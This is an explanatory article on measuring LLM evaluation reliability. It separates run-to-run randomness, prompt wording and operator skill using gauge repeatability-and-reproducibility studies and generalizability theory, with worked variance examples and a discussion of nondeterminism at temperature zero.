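# Separating model randomness, prompt wording and operator skill in AI evaluation results

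## Why the same evaluation gives different results

Evaluating the same large language model twice on the same tasks often produces different scores. The difference comes partly from randomness in the model, partly from the wording of the prompt, and partly from the people using the model. Statisticians estimate how much each source contributes by analysing variance components. Manufacturers use one such analysis, the gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, to find out whether inconsistent measurements come from an instrument or from the workers who handle it. The same design works for language models with some changes.

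*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study from autumn 2024 in which 1,298 UK adults read descriptions of an illness and chose what care each illness called for, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult a language model. Two of them received the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

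Several things could have produced the split. The model picks its words partly at random, so either message might have drawn either reply. The two messages also differed in phrasing and in content. Only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a warning sign for this kind of bleed. People commonly differ in what they think is worth reporting. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opened with a message that gave only part of the relevant information.

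Two more causes affect comparisons between participants across the whole study. Each participant received scenarios drawn at random from a set of ten, so one person could do worse than another by drawing harder ones. Scoring errors were the other cause. A program compared the medical conditions participants named with a list from physicians, allowing for misspellings. In a check against 200 hand-scored answers, it wrongly rejected two and wrongly accepted two.

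One attempt per person cannot separate these causes. Suppose GPT-4o gives the right advice 60% of the time whichever of the two messages it receives. Two people will then get one right and one wrong answer with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so they will disagree almost half the time even though neither the person nor the message affects the result. Now suppose the first message always fails and the second always succeeds. Either case could produce the same evidence, one failure and one success. Sending each message many times would show whether chance was responsible, but not whether the phrasing or the missing word "suddenly" caused the difference, because the messages differ in both. Testing that would require adding "suddenly" to the first message, changing nothing else, and sending it again.

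Keeping the causes apart requires some fixed vocabulary.

- A *task* is one question or job for the model. Benchmark papers often call it an item.
- A *run* is one generation of output from one exact prompt by one model at fixed settings.
- A *wording* is one way of phrasing a prompt that leaves the requested task and the supplied information unchanged. Adding "suddenly" to the message above is therefore not a change of wording.
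- An *operator* is the person who uses the model to do the task: a user in deployment, an evaluator in a benchmark. *Operator skill* is the part of the difference between operators that persists across tasks and repeated attempts.
- A *scorer* is whatever turns an output into a number, such as an answer key, a program, a human rater or another model.

Researchers differ on which prompt changes count as changes in wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, treat two prompts as equivalent if they have the same correct answer and neither lacks information needed to reach it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also requires the same answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Adding a request to reason step by step could therefore count as a wording change under the *Brittlebench*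 definition, but probably not under Messing's. A looser definition counts more kinds of change as wording, so it will tend to make wording look more important.

### How a model draws its words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to lecture slides from Stanford, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process, so an early pick can change everything after it. If the reply to the headache message begins "You should rest", the following tokens will probably be about dark rooms and painkillers.

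A setting called temperature controls how evenly the draw spreads over the candidates. The model first gives each candidate token i a raw score zᵢ. With temperature T, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all candidates. Take three invented candidates for the word after "You should", with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1. Changing the temperature gives these values, rounded:

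| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rest | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| call | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| see | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

*Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) explains that temperatures below 1 shift probability towards likelier tokens and temperatures above 1 shift it towards rarer ones. For example, *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing model outputs, reports that the same prompt produced 456 words with a lexical diversity of 48% at temperature 0, and 382 words with a diversity of 61% at temperature 2.

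At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Evaluators often choose it to get rid of randomness, but as Messing points out, it hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. A model that assigns 51% to "rest" and 49% to "call" will write "rest" every time, just as it would if the split were 99% to 1%. A small change to the prompt could switch the answer to "call" when the split is 51% to 49%, but would be unlikely to do so at 99% to 1%.

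Repeated greedy runs do not always produce identical outputs. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, trace this variation to the way graphics processors split up the arithmetic and handle several requests in one batch. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a result. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model picks. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that 0.2–4.9% of repeated greedy runs differ in correctness.

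Evaluators can no longer control the temperature of some models. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user sets, along with two related sampling controls. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. Evaluators can learn how much the output of these models varies only by running the same prompt repeatedly.

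### Splitting the variance

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean: Var(Y) = E[(Y − E[Y])²], where E stands for the average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the score. But variance is easier to split by source, because the variances of independent sources add up and their standard deviations do not. For a task scored 1 or 0 that the model gets right with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). At p = 0.6, the variance is 0.24 and the standard deviation is about 0.49.

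The law of total variance splits the spread of a score Y according to some other quantity X:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

The vertical bar means "for a given value of". The first term is the variance of the group averages, and the second is the average variance inside the groups. For example, if X is the wording, two runs with wording A might score 4 and 6 out of 10, and two runs with wording B might score 8 and 10. The overall mean is 7, and the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the total variance is 20/4 = 5. The averages for the two wordings are 5 and 9, each 2 away from 7, so the variance between wordings is 4. Within each wording, both scores are 1 away from their average, so the variance within wordings is 1, and the two variances add up to the total of 5.

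If we keep only one run for each wording, the remaining results might be 6 and 8, with a variance of 1, or 4 and 10, with a variance of 9. Either way, the variance within wordings is zero because a single number has no spread. All of the variation then appears to come from the wording, which is the same problem we had with the two headache messages.

Two evaluations can have the same average score but very different amounts of variation between runs and between questions. *New Report*, an overview of 2026 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were fairly consistent on any one word problem about simple tables. They were less consistent on any one question about whether an argument is logically valid, but their scores varied less from question to question. Running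 each question more times would therefore help more with the logic questions.

Applying the law twice handles three sources. Romanou and colleagues let D stand for the task, P for the altered prompt and R for the run:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E[Y|D]) + E_D[Var_P(E[Y|D,P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y|D,P)]

The first term reflects differences in difficulty between tasks, the second reflects how much the success rate on a task changes with its prompt, and the third is variation between runs of an identical prompt. Each term is a *variance component*, the share of the total variance that one source contributes. In their own experiment, Romanou and colleagues made only one run per prompt, so they could not estimate the third term. Any variation between runs was counted in the prompt term, which they therefore present as an upper bound.

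### Factors and how they combine

In statistics, a factor is something that varies in a study, such as prompt wording or operator, and its levels are the particular wordings or operators tested. An analyst has to decide what the levels represent before estimating any variance components.

A factor is *random* if its levels represent a larger population, as when an evaluator tries five wordings to learn about all the wordings users might send. It is *fixed* if only the levels tested are of interest, as when a company compares the two prompts it is considering for its product. Messing treats tasks and wordings as random, and treats model and temperature as fixed because evaluators usually select those on purpose. Whether a factor is treated as random or fixed can change the conclusion. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar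 questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second. A claim about the wider universe has to account for chance in which questions the benchmark includes.

Two factors are *crossed* if every level of one is combined with every level of the other, for example when each of ten users sends the same five prompts. One factor is *nested* in another if each of its levels occurs within only one level of the other, for example when every user writes their own prompt. Prompts are nearly always nested within users in ordinary use, so an analyst looking at chat logs cannot easily tell whether a user did badly because of the wording or for some other reason. Bean and colleagues also nested participants within models, since each participant who was given a model used only one. Comparing two of their models therefore also means comparing different people, and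 random assignment keeps that comparison fair on average.

An *interaction* is a joint effect of two factors, as when a wording helps one model and hurts another. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, running each model 100 times with each of ten prompts. Grok 4.1 ranked first in originality when the prompt told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, but as low as eleventh with other prompts. A ranking based on any one prompt would therefore misdescribe the result. Detecting an interaction requires repeated runs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that with only one run for each combination of model and prompt, a real interaction can't be distinguished from random variation.

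### What each source means in practice

Separating the sources of variation is useful because they call for different remedies. In an example from the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, an evaluator adds tasks when the problem is disagreement between raters, and gains nothing.

If most of the variance lies between runs of the same prompt, an evaluator can reduce it by averaging more runs. Similarly, a user who dislikes one answer can ask again without changing the prompt, which Haase and colleagues suggest may be enough. If most of the variance lies between wordings, more runs of one prompt will hardly help. In the four-score example, the variance was 4 between wordings and 1 between runs. If those are the true components for a large population of wordings, the average of 100 runs with one randomly chosen wording has a variance of 4 + 1/100 = 4.01, while the average of four runs, each with a different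 wording, has a variance of 4/4 + 1/4 = 1.25. When wording matters most, an evaluator should therefore spread the runs over several wordings. An organisation that deploys the model can also standardise the prompt so that its users no longer differ in wording.

Differences in operator skill can be addressed by training, or by a product that requires less skill from its users. The medical study indicates how much operator skill can affect results. Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with participants, they did so in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, depending on the model, and participants included a relevant condition in their own final answers less than 34.5% of the time. A standard form asking about each symptom might have closed much of the first gap. It would have done little about the second, which arose when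 participants left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may narrow both gaps, but extra runs would not have shown Bean and colleagues where the loss occurred.

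## Laying out the study as a gauge R&R experiment

In a gauge repeatability and reproducibility (R&R) study, several operators each measure the same factory parts more than once, so that an analyst can separate differences between the parts from measurement error. General Motors developed one version in the 1960s, and the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade association, took it over in 1989 (Wheeler, 2021, *Problems With the AIAG Gauge R&R Study*). Many other industries now use it.

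A small data set in Wheeler's *Gauge R&R Methods Compared* (2013) has the usual layout. Three operators each measured the thickness of five gaskets twice, giving 30 measurements in 15 pairs. The two measurements in a pair share an operator and a gasket, so any difference between them is measurement error. Differences between pairs may come from the gaskets or the operators. Because every operator measured every gasket, an analyst can average over operators to compare gaskets, and over gaskets to compare operators.

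AIAG's *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2010) lists conditions the study must meet to work. The operators should be people who normally use the instrument. They should measure the parts in random order, so that any drift in the instrument spreads over the whole study, and they should not know which numbered part they are holding. If the study has no separate estimate of how much production varies, the parts must cover the full production range. The parts must also stay the same from one measurement to the next.

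### The model and its indices

The analysis treats each measurement as a sum of effects:

Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + Pᵢ + Oⱼ + (PO)ᵢⱼ + Eᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the overall mean, Pᵢ is how far part i lies from it, and Oⱼ is how far operator j reads high or low on average. The interaction (PO)ᵢⱼ is specific to one operator and one part, as when an operator squeezes the softest gasket harder than the others do. Eᵢⱼₖ is the error left over on repeat k. If the effects are independent, their variances add up:

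σ²_total = σ²_P + σ²_O + σ²_PO + σ²_E

JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), a page of documentation for statistical software, groups these components as follows:

- Repeatability is σ²_E, the variation when one operator measures one part again.
- Reproducibility is σ²_O + σ²_PO, the variation that different operators add.
- Gauge R&R is the sum of the two, σ²_GRR = σ²_E + σ²_O + σ²_PO.

Outside gauge studies, reproducibility often has a wider meaning. In ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of the international standard ISO 5725, reproducibility conditions involve different laboratories, operators and equipment. Repeatability conditions hold all of these constant over a short period. ISO treats the two as the extremes of precision, with intermediate conditions between them. In the guide to gauge studies from the standards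 body ASTM (2017), only the operator changes. When language models are evaluated, a second evaluator may also use a different hosting service, software version or scorer, and a gauge study would attribute the effects of these changes to the evaluator unless it recorded them as separate factors.

Two indices summarise the result. The gauge percentage compares the standard deviation of the measurement system with the total:

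%GRR = 100 × σ_GRR / σ_total

The number of distinct categories (ndc) is roughly how many groups of parts the gauge can tell apart. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, give the formula, which analysts round down to a whole number:

ndc = 1.41 × σ_P / σ_GRR

AIAG generally considers a measurement system acceptable if its gauge percentage is under 10% and unacceptable if it is over 30%. Between those limits, the decision depends on the importance of the measurement and the cost of a better instrument. AIAG also wants at least five distinct categories, which is slightly stricter than the 30% limit. At 30%, the formula gives 4.5 categories, which rounds down to four, so a gauge needs about 27% or less to reach five.

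AIAG warns against using its limits as the only test. The indices are uncertain estimates, and a supplier can lower the percentage by choosing parts that vary more than its real production does. The right limit also depends on the purpose. In AIAG's example, a room thermostat can have a gauge percentage of up to 30% and still keep people comfortable, while a laboratory may need a much better one. Jiang and Yang also cite the statisticians Woodall and Borror, who recommend checking how often measurement error would lead to a wrong decision, such as rejecting a good part, because the ratios don't measure this.

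### Why the percentages do not add up

The statistician Donald Wheeler has long objected to the AIAG method's practice of reporting each source's standard deviation as a percentage of the total standard deviation, because standard deviations do not add up the way variances do. Ermer (2006), in *Improved Gage R&R Measurement Studies*, makes the same objection with a right triangle. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 and the parts have one of 4, the total is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The two sources are then 60% and 80% of the total standard deviation, which add up to 140%. Their shares of the total variance are 9/25 = 36% and 16/25 = 64%, which add up to 100%.

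Ermer also applied different methods to one set of real measurements. The AIAG calculation attributed 15.7% of the variation to the equipment, 17.8% to the operators and 97.2% to the parts, a total of about 131%. An analysis of variance gave 3.5%, 2.2% and 94.4%. A manager who read the first set of figures as shares of the total might spend money improving a gauge when most of the variation came from the production process.

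Wheeler prefers the *intraclass correlation*, which is the part variance divided by the total variance. It equals the correlation between two measurements of the same part. In an example from SAS, another maker of statistical software, it is 0.93, which earns the best grade in Wheeler's scheme, "First Class". But the same variances give a gauge percentage of about 26%, near the top of AIAG's middle band, where a gauge may be acceptable for some uses.

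A ratio of standard deviations correctly compares the widths of two spreads, but it is misleading when read as a share of a whole (Wheeler, 2011, *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies*). A study of how much model randomness, wording and people each contribute should therefore report variances. It can also give standard deviations to show how many points a typical score might move.

### Replacing parts with tasks

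The simplest translation to language models replaces the part with a task, the operator with a person and the repeat with a run. In a version of Wheeler's gasket study, three people would each use a model twice on each of the same five tasks, and a scorer would grade the 30 outputs. Repeatability would then represent the model's randomness, and reproducibility would represent differences between the people.

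Researchers have already run gauge studies on machine learning outputs. *Uncertainty-quantified Pulse Signal Recovery from Facial Video using Regularized Stochastic Interpolants* (2026) tests a system that recovers a person's pulse from a video of their face. Most of the variation was between parts, and the least came from repeated measurements of the same frequency bin (a narrow band of the signal). The system takes video as input, so the measurement doesn't depend on anyone's wording of a prompt.

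AIAG's advice to mix the order of parts in a factory study also applies to the people, tasks and runs in an AI evaluation. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol for sending the same prompt to a model many times, warns that a provider can change the software behind a model without changing its version number. If one person works on Monday and another on Friday, and the provider makes such a change on Wednesday, the change would look like a difference in skill. Mixing the order prevents one person's runs from all coming before the change.

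AIAG notes that operators may make almost no difference to an instrument that prints a number when someone presses a button. An evaluator who runs a benchmark program with prewritten prompts has similarly little influence on the result. A person typing a question into a chatbot has far more, which is the main reason the translation from gauge studies to AI evaluation fails.

### Where the comparison fails

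In the gauge study, every operator measures the same gasket. In a study of language models, people may start from the same task but send the model different messages. Participants in Bean and colleagues' medical study who left out relevant information in effect gave the instrument a different part to measure. People also act on the model's reply, by asking follow-up questions, trusting it or ignoring it.

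This changes what a large reproducibility component means. A factory wants the component to be small because a gasket has the same thickness whoever measures it. A medical model, however, should respond differently when a person mentions that a headache came on suddenly. Some of the variation between operators therefore comes from the model responding correctly to different information, but a gauge percentage would count all of it as measurement error.

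A repeat is also different from a run. An operator who measures a gasket again repeats the same action on the same object, but a person who attempts a task again may write a new prompt, so the results can differ because of the prompt as well as the model's randomness. The study can isolate the randomness by saving the first prompt and submitting it again, as the replay experiments in a later section do.

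People also remember what they did last time. They recognize a task when they read it again, so hiding its number, as factories do with parts, would not help. Repeatability will look worse than it is if they learn from the first attempt and do better on the second, and better than it is if they reuse the answer they remember. AIAG has a separate chapter for tests that destroy or change the part, and a person's second attempt at a task belongs with those. One alternative is to give each person several similar tasks instead of repeating one, but any difference in difficulty between the tasks then counts as repeatability.

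Prompt wording has no direct counterpart in the factory. SAS's *Terminology* comes closest by allowing "operator" to mean any condition that affects a measurement, such as a set-up procedure or the temperature. An evaluator could therefore replace five operators with five wordings, but the standard two-factor design cannot then include people as well. AIAG tells operators to follow their usual procedure and counts the differences between their procedures as reproducibility. If an evaluator likewise lets each person write prompts in their usual way, the effect of wording cannot be separated from the effect of the person.

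The standard procedures also assume that parts and operators do not interact. In Haase and colleagues' study, creativity rankings changed with the prompt, which is a reason to doubt that assumption for language models. Analysis of variance can estimate the interaction if the study includes repeats. *A Review of Methods for Measurement Systems Capability Analysis* (Burdick, Borror and Montgomery, 2003) recommends analysis of variance because it gives efficient estimates of the variance components, along with confidence intervals. The review covers crossed and nested factors and cites other work for studies that do not fit the two-factor design.

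### The thing being measured

In a factory, the parts are what is measured. Differences between them are the signal, and a gauge looks better when they vary more. If a study is meant to find out which tasks are hard for a particular model, tasks can take the place of parts. Most benchmarks are instead meant to compare models, so differences between models are the signal and differences between tasks are a nuisance. If tasks were treated as the parts in such a benchmark, adding some very easy and very hard ones would lower the gauge percentage without making the benchmark better at separating two models.

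Researchers make different choices here, and their reliability figures are not comparable as a result. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) takes the AI system as the thing being measured. It argues that Messing's analysis, which takes the individual item, answers a question about the quality of annotations and not about whether a benchmark is valid. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measures each model's profile of preferences over a set of outcomes, using several different instruments. Its main index is

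σ²_model×instrument×outcome / (σ²_model×instrument×outcome + σ²_model×outcome)

A value near 1 means a model's profile changes almost completely from one instrument to another. The result then describes one pairing of model and instrument, and would be a poor guide to the model's general preferences.

The AIAG limits are also poorly suited to right-or-wrong scores. ISO 5725 covers only measurements on a continuous scale, and AIAG has separate methods for pass-or-fail inspection. Suppose a model succeeds on three tasks with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The variance between tasks is 0.06. The variance between runs is p(1 − p) for each task, which averages (0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16)/3 = 0.19. The gauge percentage for a single run is therefore 100 × √(0.19/0.25) = 87%, far above the limit of 30%, even though the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. If each task's score is averaged over 50 runs,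 the run variance falls to 0.0038 and the gauge percentage to about 24%. The 87% mostly reflects how little information one right-or-wrong answer contains, so it is not a good reason to reject the model or the benchmark.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a broader version of the same analysis, which allows any number of factors and lets the researcher choose what to measure. It divides the single error term of classical test theory among the raters, tasks, occasions and other conditions under which someone might have taken the test. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on educational and psychological testing, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is now the usual reference for the calculations.

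In this theory, the *object of measurement* is whatever the scores are supposed to describe, such as a student or a model. A *facet* is any other factor that affects the scores, and the *universe* is the full set of conditions to which the researcher wants the result to apply. A G-study estimates the variance components, and a D-study uses them to predict how precise a new design would be. A later section on design projections shows this calculation.

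A fully crossed design with k factors and one observation per combination has 2ᵏ − 1 components, one for each factor and one for each interaction. For example, *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) crosses 300 people with 2 writing tasks, 6 encoders and 4 scoring heads, which are two parts of an automated essay scorer. This gives 14,400 scores and 15 components. Each combination occurs once, so the analysis cannot separate the four-way interaction from random error. Repeating each combination would add a sixteenth component for the error alone.

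The theory also separates two uses of a score. Suppose several models each attempt the same n tasks, and let M stand for model and T for task. The *generalizability coefficient* applies to rankings:

Eρ² = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT / n)

The *index of dependability* applies to the scores themselves:

Φ = σ²_M / (σ²_M + (σ²_T + σ²_MT) / n)

If each model attempts each task once, σ²_MT includes run-to-run error. The first formula omits the variance between tasks, σ²_T, because a hard set of tasks lowers every model's average by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. That variance does affect absolute claims such as "this model solves 83% of problems like these". With invented variance components of 1 for models, 6 for tasks and 3 for their interaction, 30 tasks give a generalizability coefficient of 1/1.1 = 0.91 for ranking models and an index of dependability of 1/1.3 = 0.77 for estimating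 each model's absolute score.

Both coefficients depend on how much the objects of measurement differ, just as the gauge percentage depends on the choice of parts. In Żatuchin's data, each score is the number of brands a model names when asked for recommendations. With five runs per prompt, the generalizability coefficient is 0.96 across 250 different questions, but 0.27 (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.52) across five versions of a single question put to Gemini. Five runs were easily enough to distinguish questions that differ a lot but may be far too few for questions that hardly differ, so the number of runs recommended in one study can't simply be copied to another.

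### Four ways to lay out the study

When people write their own prompts, each prompt belongs to one person and one task. The model for a score is then

Y = μ + T + O + (TO) + Q + R

where T is the task, O the operator, (TO) the operator's particular strength or weakness on that task, Q the effect of the prompt written on that occasion, and R the run. Q covers both the wording of the prompt and the information in it. Take invented variances of 4 for tasks, 1 for operators, 0.5 for the interaction, 1.5 for prompts and 3 for runs, a total of 10. The table compares what four layouts could recover. In the last two, every person attempts the same set of tasks.

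| Layout | What it separates | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt and one run per person | Nothing | Person, task (if tasks differ), prompt and run |
| Fixed wordings crossed with tasks and runs, without people | Task, wording, their interaction, and run | Nothing among these, but it contains no information about people |
| People write their own prompts, each run once | Task and the average difference between people | The person's strength on a task, the prompt and the run |
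| People's saved prompts, each run many times | Task, the average difference between people, and run | The person's strength on a task, the prompt's wording and its information |

In the first layout, if each person gets a different task, the analyst sees a total variance of 10 and can't split it by source. Giving everyone the same task would remove the 4 that comes from tasks, but the analyst still couldn't split the remaining 6, as with the two headache messages.

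The second layout suits automated evaluation because it needs no participants. Messing uses it, with tasks, wordings and runs all crossed. The layout requires more than one run of each prompt to separate the interaction from the run variance. It also requires more than one wording because, as Żatuchin notes, an audit that repeats a single prompt cannot estimate the effect of phrasing, however many runs it includes. Its greatest weakness is that a researcher chooses the wordings. Real users may vary their phrasing more, and they will also leave things out.

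The third layout resembles ordinary use of a chatbot. In the example, it would recover the 4 for tasks and the 1 for operators, but combine the rest into a single component of 0.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 5. An organisation could not tell from that 5 whether to average several runs or train its staff in writing prompts.

The fourth layout divides the 5 into 3 for runs and 2 for everything connected with one person's prompt for one task. Adding it to the third takes little extra work, since the researcher only has to save the prompts and submit them again. Dividing the 2 is harder. If people wrote two prompts for each task, the study could split it into the 0.5 and the 1.5, although their memory of the first prompt would affect the second. Editing the saved prompts one feature at a time could separate wording from information. Resubmitting prompts also leaves out whatever people do after reading the reply,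 so measuring skill in asking follow-up questions or judging the answer requires a study with people present.

### Choosing random or fixed factors

An analyst can treat a factor as random if a repeat of the study would use new levels of it, and as fixed if it would use the same levels.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies this reasoning to an exam in Chinese. It treats raters and individual writing tasks as random because another exam would use different ones. It treats task type as fixed because every exam contains the same two types, a story and an email reply.

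Treating wording as random or fixed can change the generalizability coefficient considerably. Suppose an evaluator compares models using two wordings. The variance between models is 4, the variance from the interaction of model and wording is 2, and the other error variance in each model's average is 0.5. Averaging over two wordings halves the interaction's contribution to 1. If wording is random, that 1 is error, because other wordings would have favoured other models, and the coefficient is 4/(4 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.73. If wording is fixed, the 1 is a real difference between the models on those two prompts, and the coefficient is (4 + 1)/5.5 = 0.91. The second coefficient is higher because it covers only those two prompts. It would suit a company that will never use any others, but would mislead one whose customers write their own.

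For a study of language models, the factors usually work out as follows.

**Tasks** are a random factor when they represent a wider area of ability, as they usually do in a benchmark. They are a fixed factor if the model will only do those tasks, such as filling in the same four forms every day.

**People** are a random factor when they represent a population of users, and a fixed factor when a particular team will do all the future work and the manager wants to know whether one member scores consistently lower than the others. Michael Petrovich, a reader of Wheeler's column who has looked at thousands of industrial measurement systems, thinks many gauge studies should treat operators as fixed for this reason. Wheeler agrees that the distinction matters and says the AIAG method assumes operators are random.

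**Wordings** are harder to treat as random because nobody has a list of all possible wordings to sample from. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample of commonly used strategies: a basic prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one that imitates a search for supporting documents. These families were chosen deliberately, and under Messing's definition they differ in more than wording, so they are better evidence about switching between common strategies than about ordinary rephrasing.

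**Runs** are always random, because nobody is interested in one particular draw of the tokens.

**Settings** such as temperature are normally fixed, as in Messing's analysis.

**Models** are fixed in most comparisons. Żatuchin recommends this because differences between models are systematic. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) instead treats models as a random sample, along with four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software frameworks around a model). This tests whether a model's position would stay the same with a different benchmark or scaffold. The interaction of model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variance, so a model's position depended heavily on the benchmark. But the main analysis had only five models, and three alternative analyses gave generalizability coefficients of 0.58, 0.00 and 0.37, with confidence intervals that all ran from 0.00 to at least 0.75.

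A random factor needs many levels because its variance is hard to estimate from a few. Even if the effects follow a normal distribution and the analyst observes them without error, ten levels give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 3.3 times the estimated variance. With three levels, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 40 times the estimate. Adding runs does not help, since it only makes the average for each existing level more precise. A study with three wordings or three people can compare those three, but it gives a very poor estimate of how much wordings or people vary in general.

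## Measuring how much a model varies on an identical prompt

To measure a model's own randomness, an evaluator sends it the same prompt K times and looks at how much the scores differ. Every run has to use exactly the same model version, prompt (including any system instructions), settings and tools. Each run should start in a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

This variation is harder to measure for an agent, which is a model that uses tools and acts on the results over many steps. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists where differences between runs can arise. A memory feature or a document search can change the text that reaches the model even when the user's message stays the same. A web page or database can change between runs, so the same action returns a different result. Hydari and Iqbal suggest freezing the assembled prompt and replaying recorded tool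 outputs. An evaluator interested in real deployment may prefer live tools, but the measured variance will then include variance caused by changes in the outside world.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) has a typical design. It asked each model 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, 30 times each, with a minute between runs of the same prompt and a temperature of 1, to resemble what ordinary users get.

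### Estimating the variance

The run variance of a score of 1 or 0 is p(1 − p), as before, but the evaluator does not know the true success rate p. Using the observed rate p̂ instead gives p̂(1 − p̂), which is too small on average. Take two runs with p = 0.7. They agree 58% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and disagree 42% of the time, which gives 0.25. The average estimate is 0.105, half the true value of 0.21. Multiplying by K/(K − 1) removes the bias:

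s² = K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

With two runs the correction doubles the estimate, and with 20 it adds about 5%. For a benchmark, the evaluator calculates s² for each task and averages the results. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimator and notes that it assumes independent runs. Caching by the provider, which reuses work from earlier requests, could break that assumption.

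### Why repeats come before wordings

An evaluator who wants to know how much wording matters will compare the average scores of several prompts. Those averages differ partly by chance:

Var(observed prompt averages) = σ²_wording + σ²_run / K

Suppose two prompts both have a true success rate of 70%, and the evaluator runs each 20 times. The variance of each observed average is 0.21/20 = 0.0105. The difference between the two averages has twice that variance, 0.021, so its standard deviation is 0.145, or 14.5 percentage points. A gap of 15 points or more will appear in well over a third of such experiments, even though the wording has no effect.

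Once the run variance is known, the evaluator can subtract it from the variance observed between wordings. If a large set of wordings, each run 20 times, has averages with a variance of 0.016, their standard deviation is 12.6 points. Subtracting the 0.0105 due to run variance leaves 0.0055, so the true standard deviation between wordings is nearer 7.4 points. The result can be negative when the real differences are small, which usually means the study had too few runs or wordings to detect them.

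The same subtraction applies to differences between tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) tested it with five answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Without the subtraction, the estimate had a typical error of about 70%, even when Wang resampled the data up to 2,000 questions. Adding questions cannot reduce the bias, because it is the same on every question.

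### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the need for this work. As explained earlier, greedy runs can still differ because computers round as they add. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces these differences to changes in batch size. A server processes requests from several users together, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the service is. The paper shows that the common explanation, that the many processors inside a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, because the same matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on the same data gives exactly the same result.

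The lab asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close two tokens must be for this to happen. They ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared its top choice at 32,640 steps. The choice changed at 62 steps, all among the 4.3% where the two leading tokens had almost equal raw scores. In a second test, which varied the number format, the choice changed at 320 steps with bfloat16 (a common 16-bit format), at 45 with a more precise 16-bit format, and at none with 32-bit numbers.

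Such small rates add up over a long answer. If each token has an independent 1% chance of changing, 63% of 100-token answers will contain at least one change. The variation can also depend on text length. Batch size had no effect on the model's scores for 512-token texts, but it changed more than half of the scores for 256-token texts. An evaluator who checked only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the model was deterministic.

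Benchmark scores can vary widely when a model is given identical prompts. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five hosted models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs. On college maths questions preceded by worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it never produced the same text all ten times. Longer outputs were less stable. A Llama model run on the researchers' own machines, without the usual server speed optimisations, gave identical results every time.

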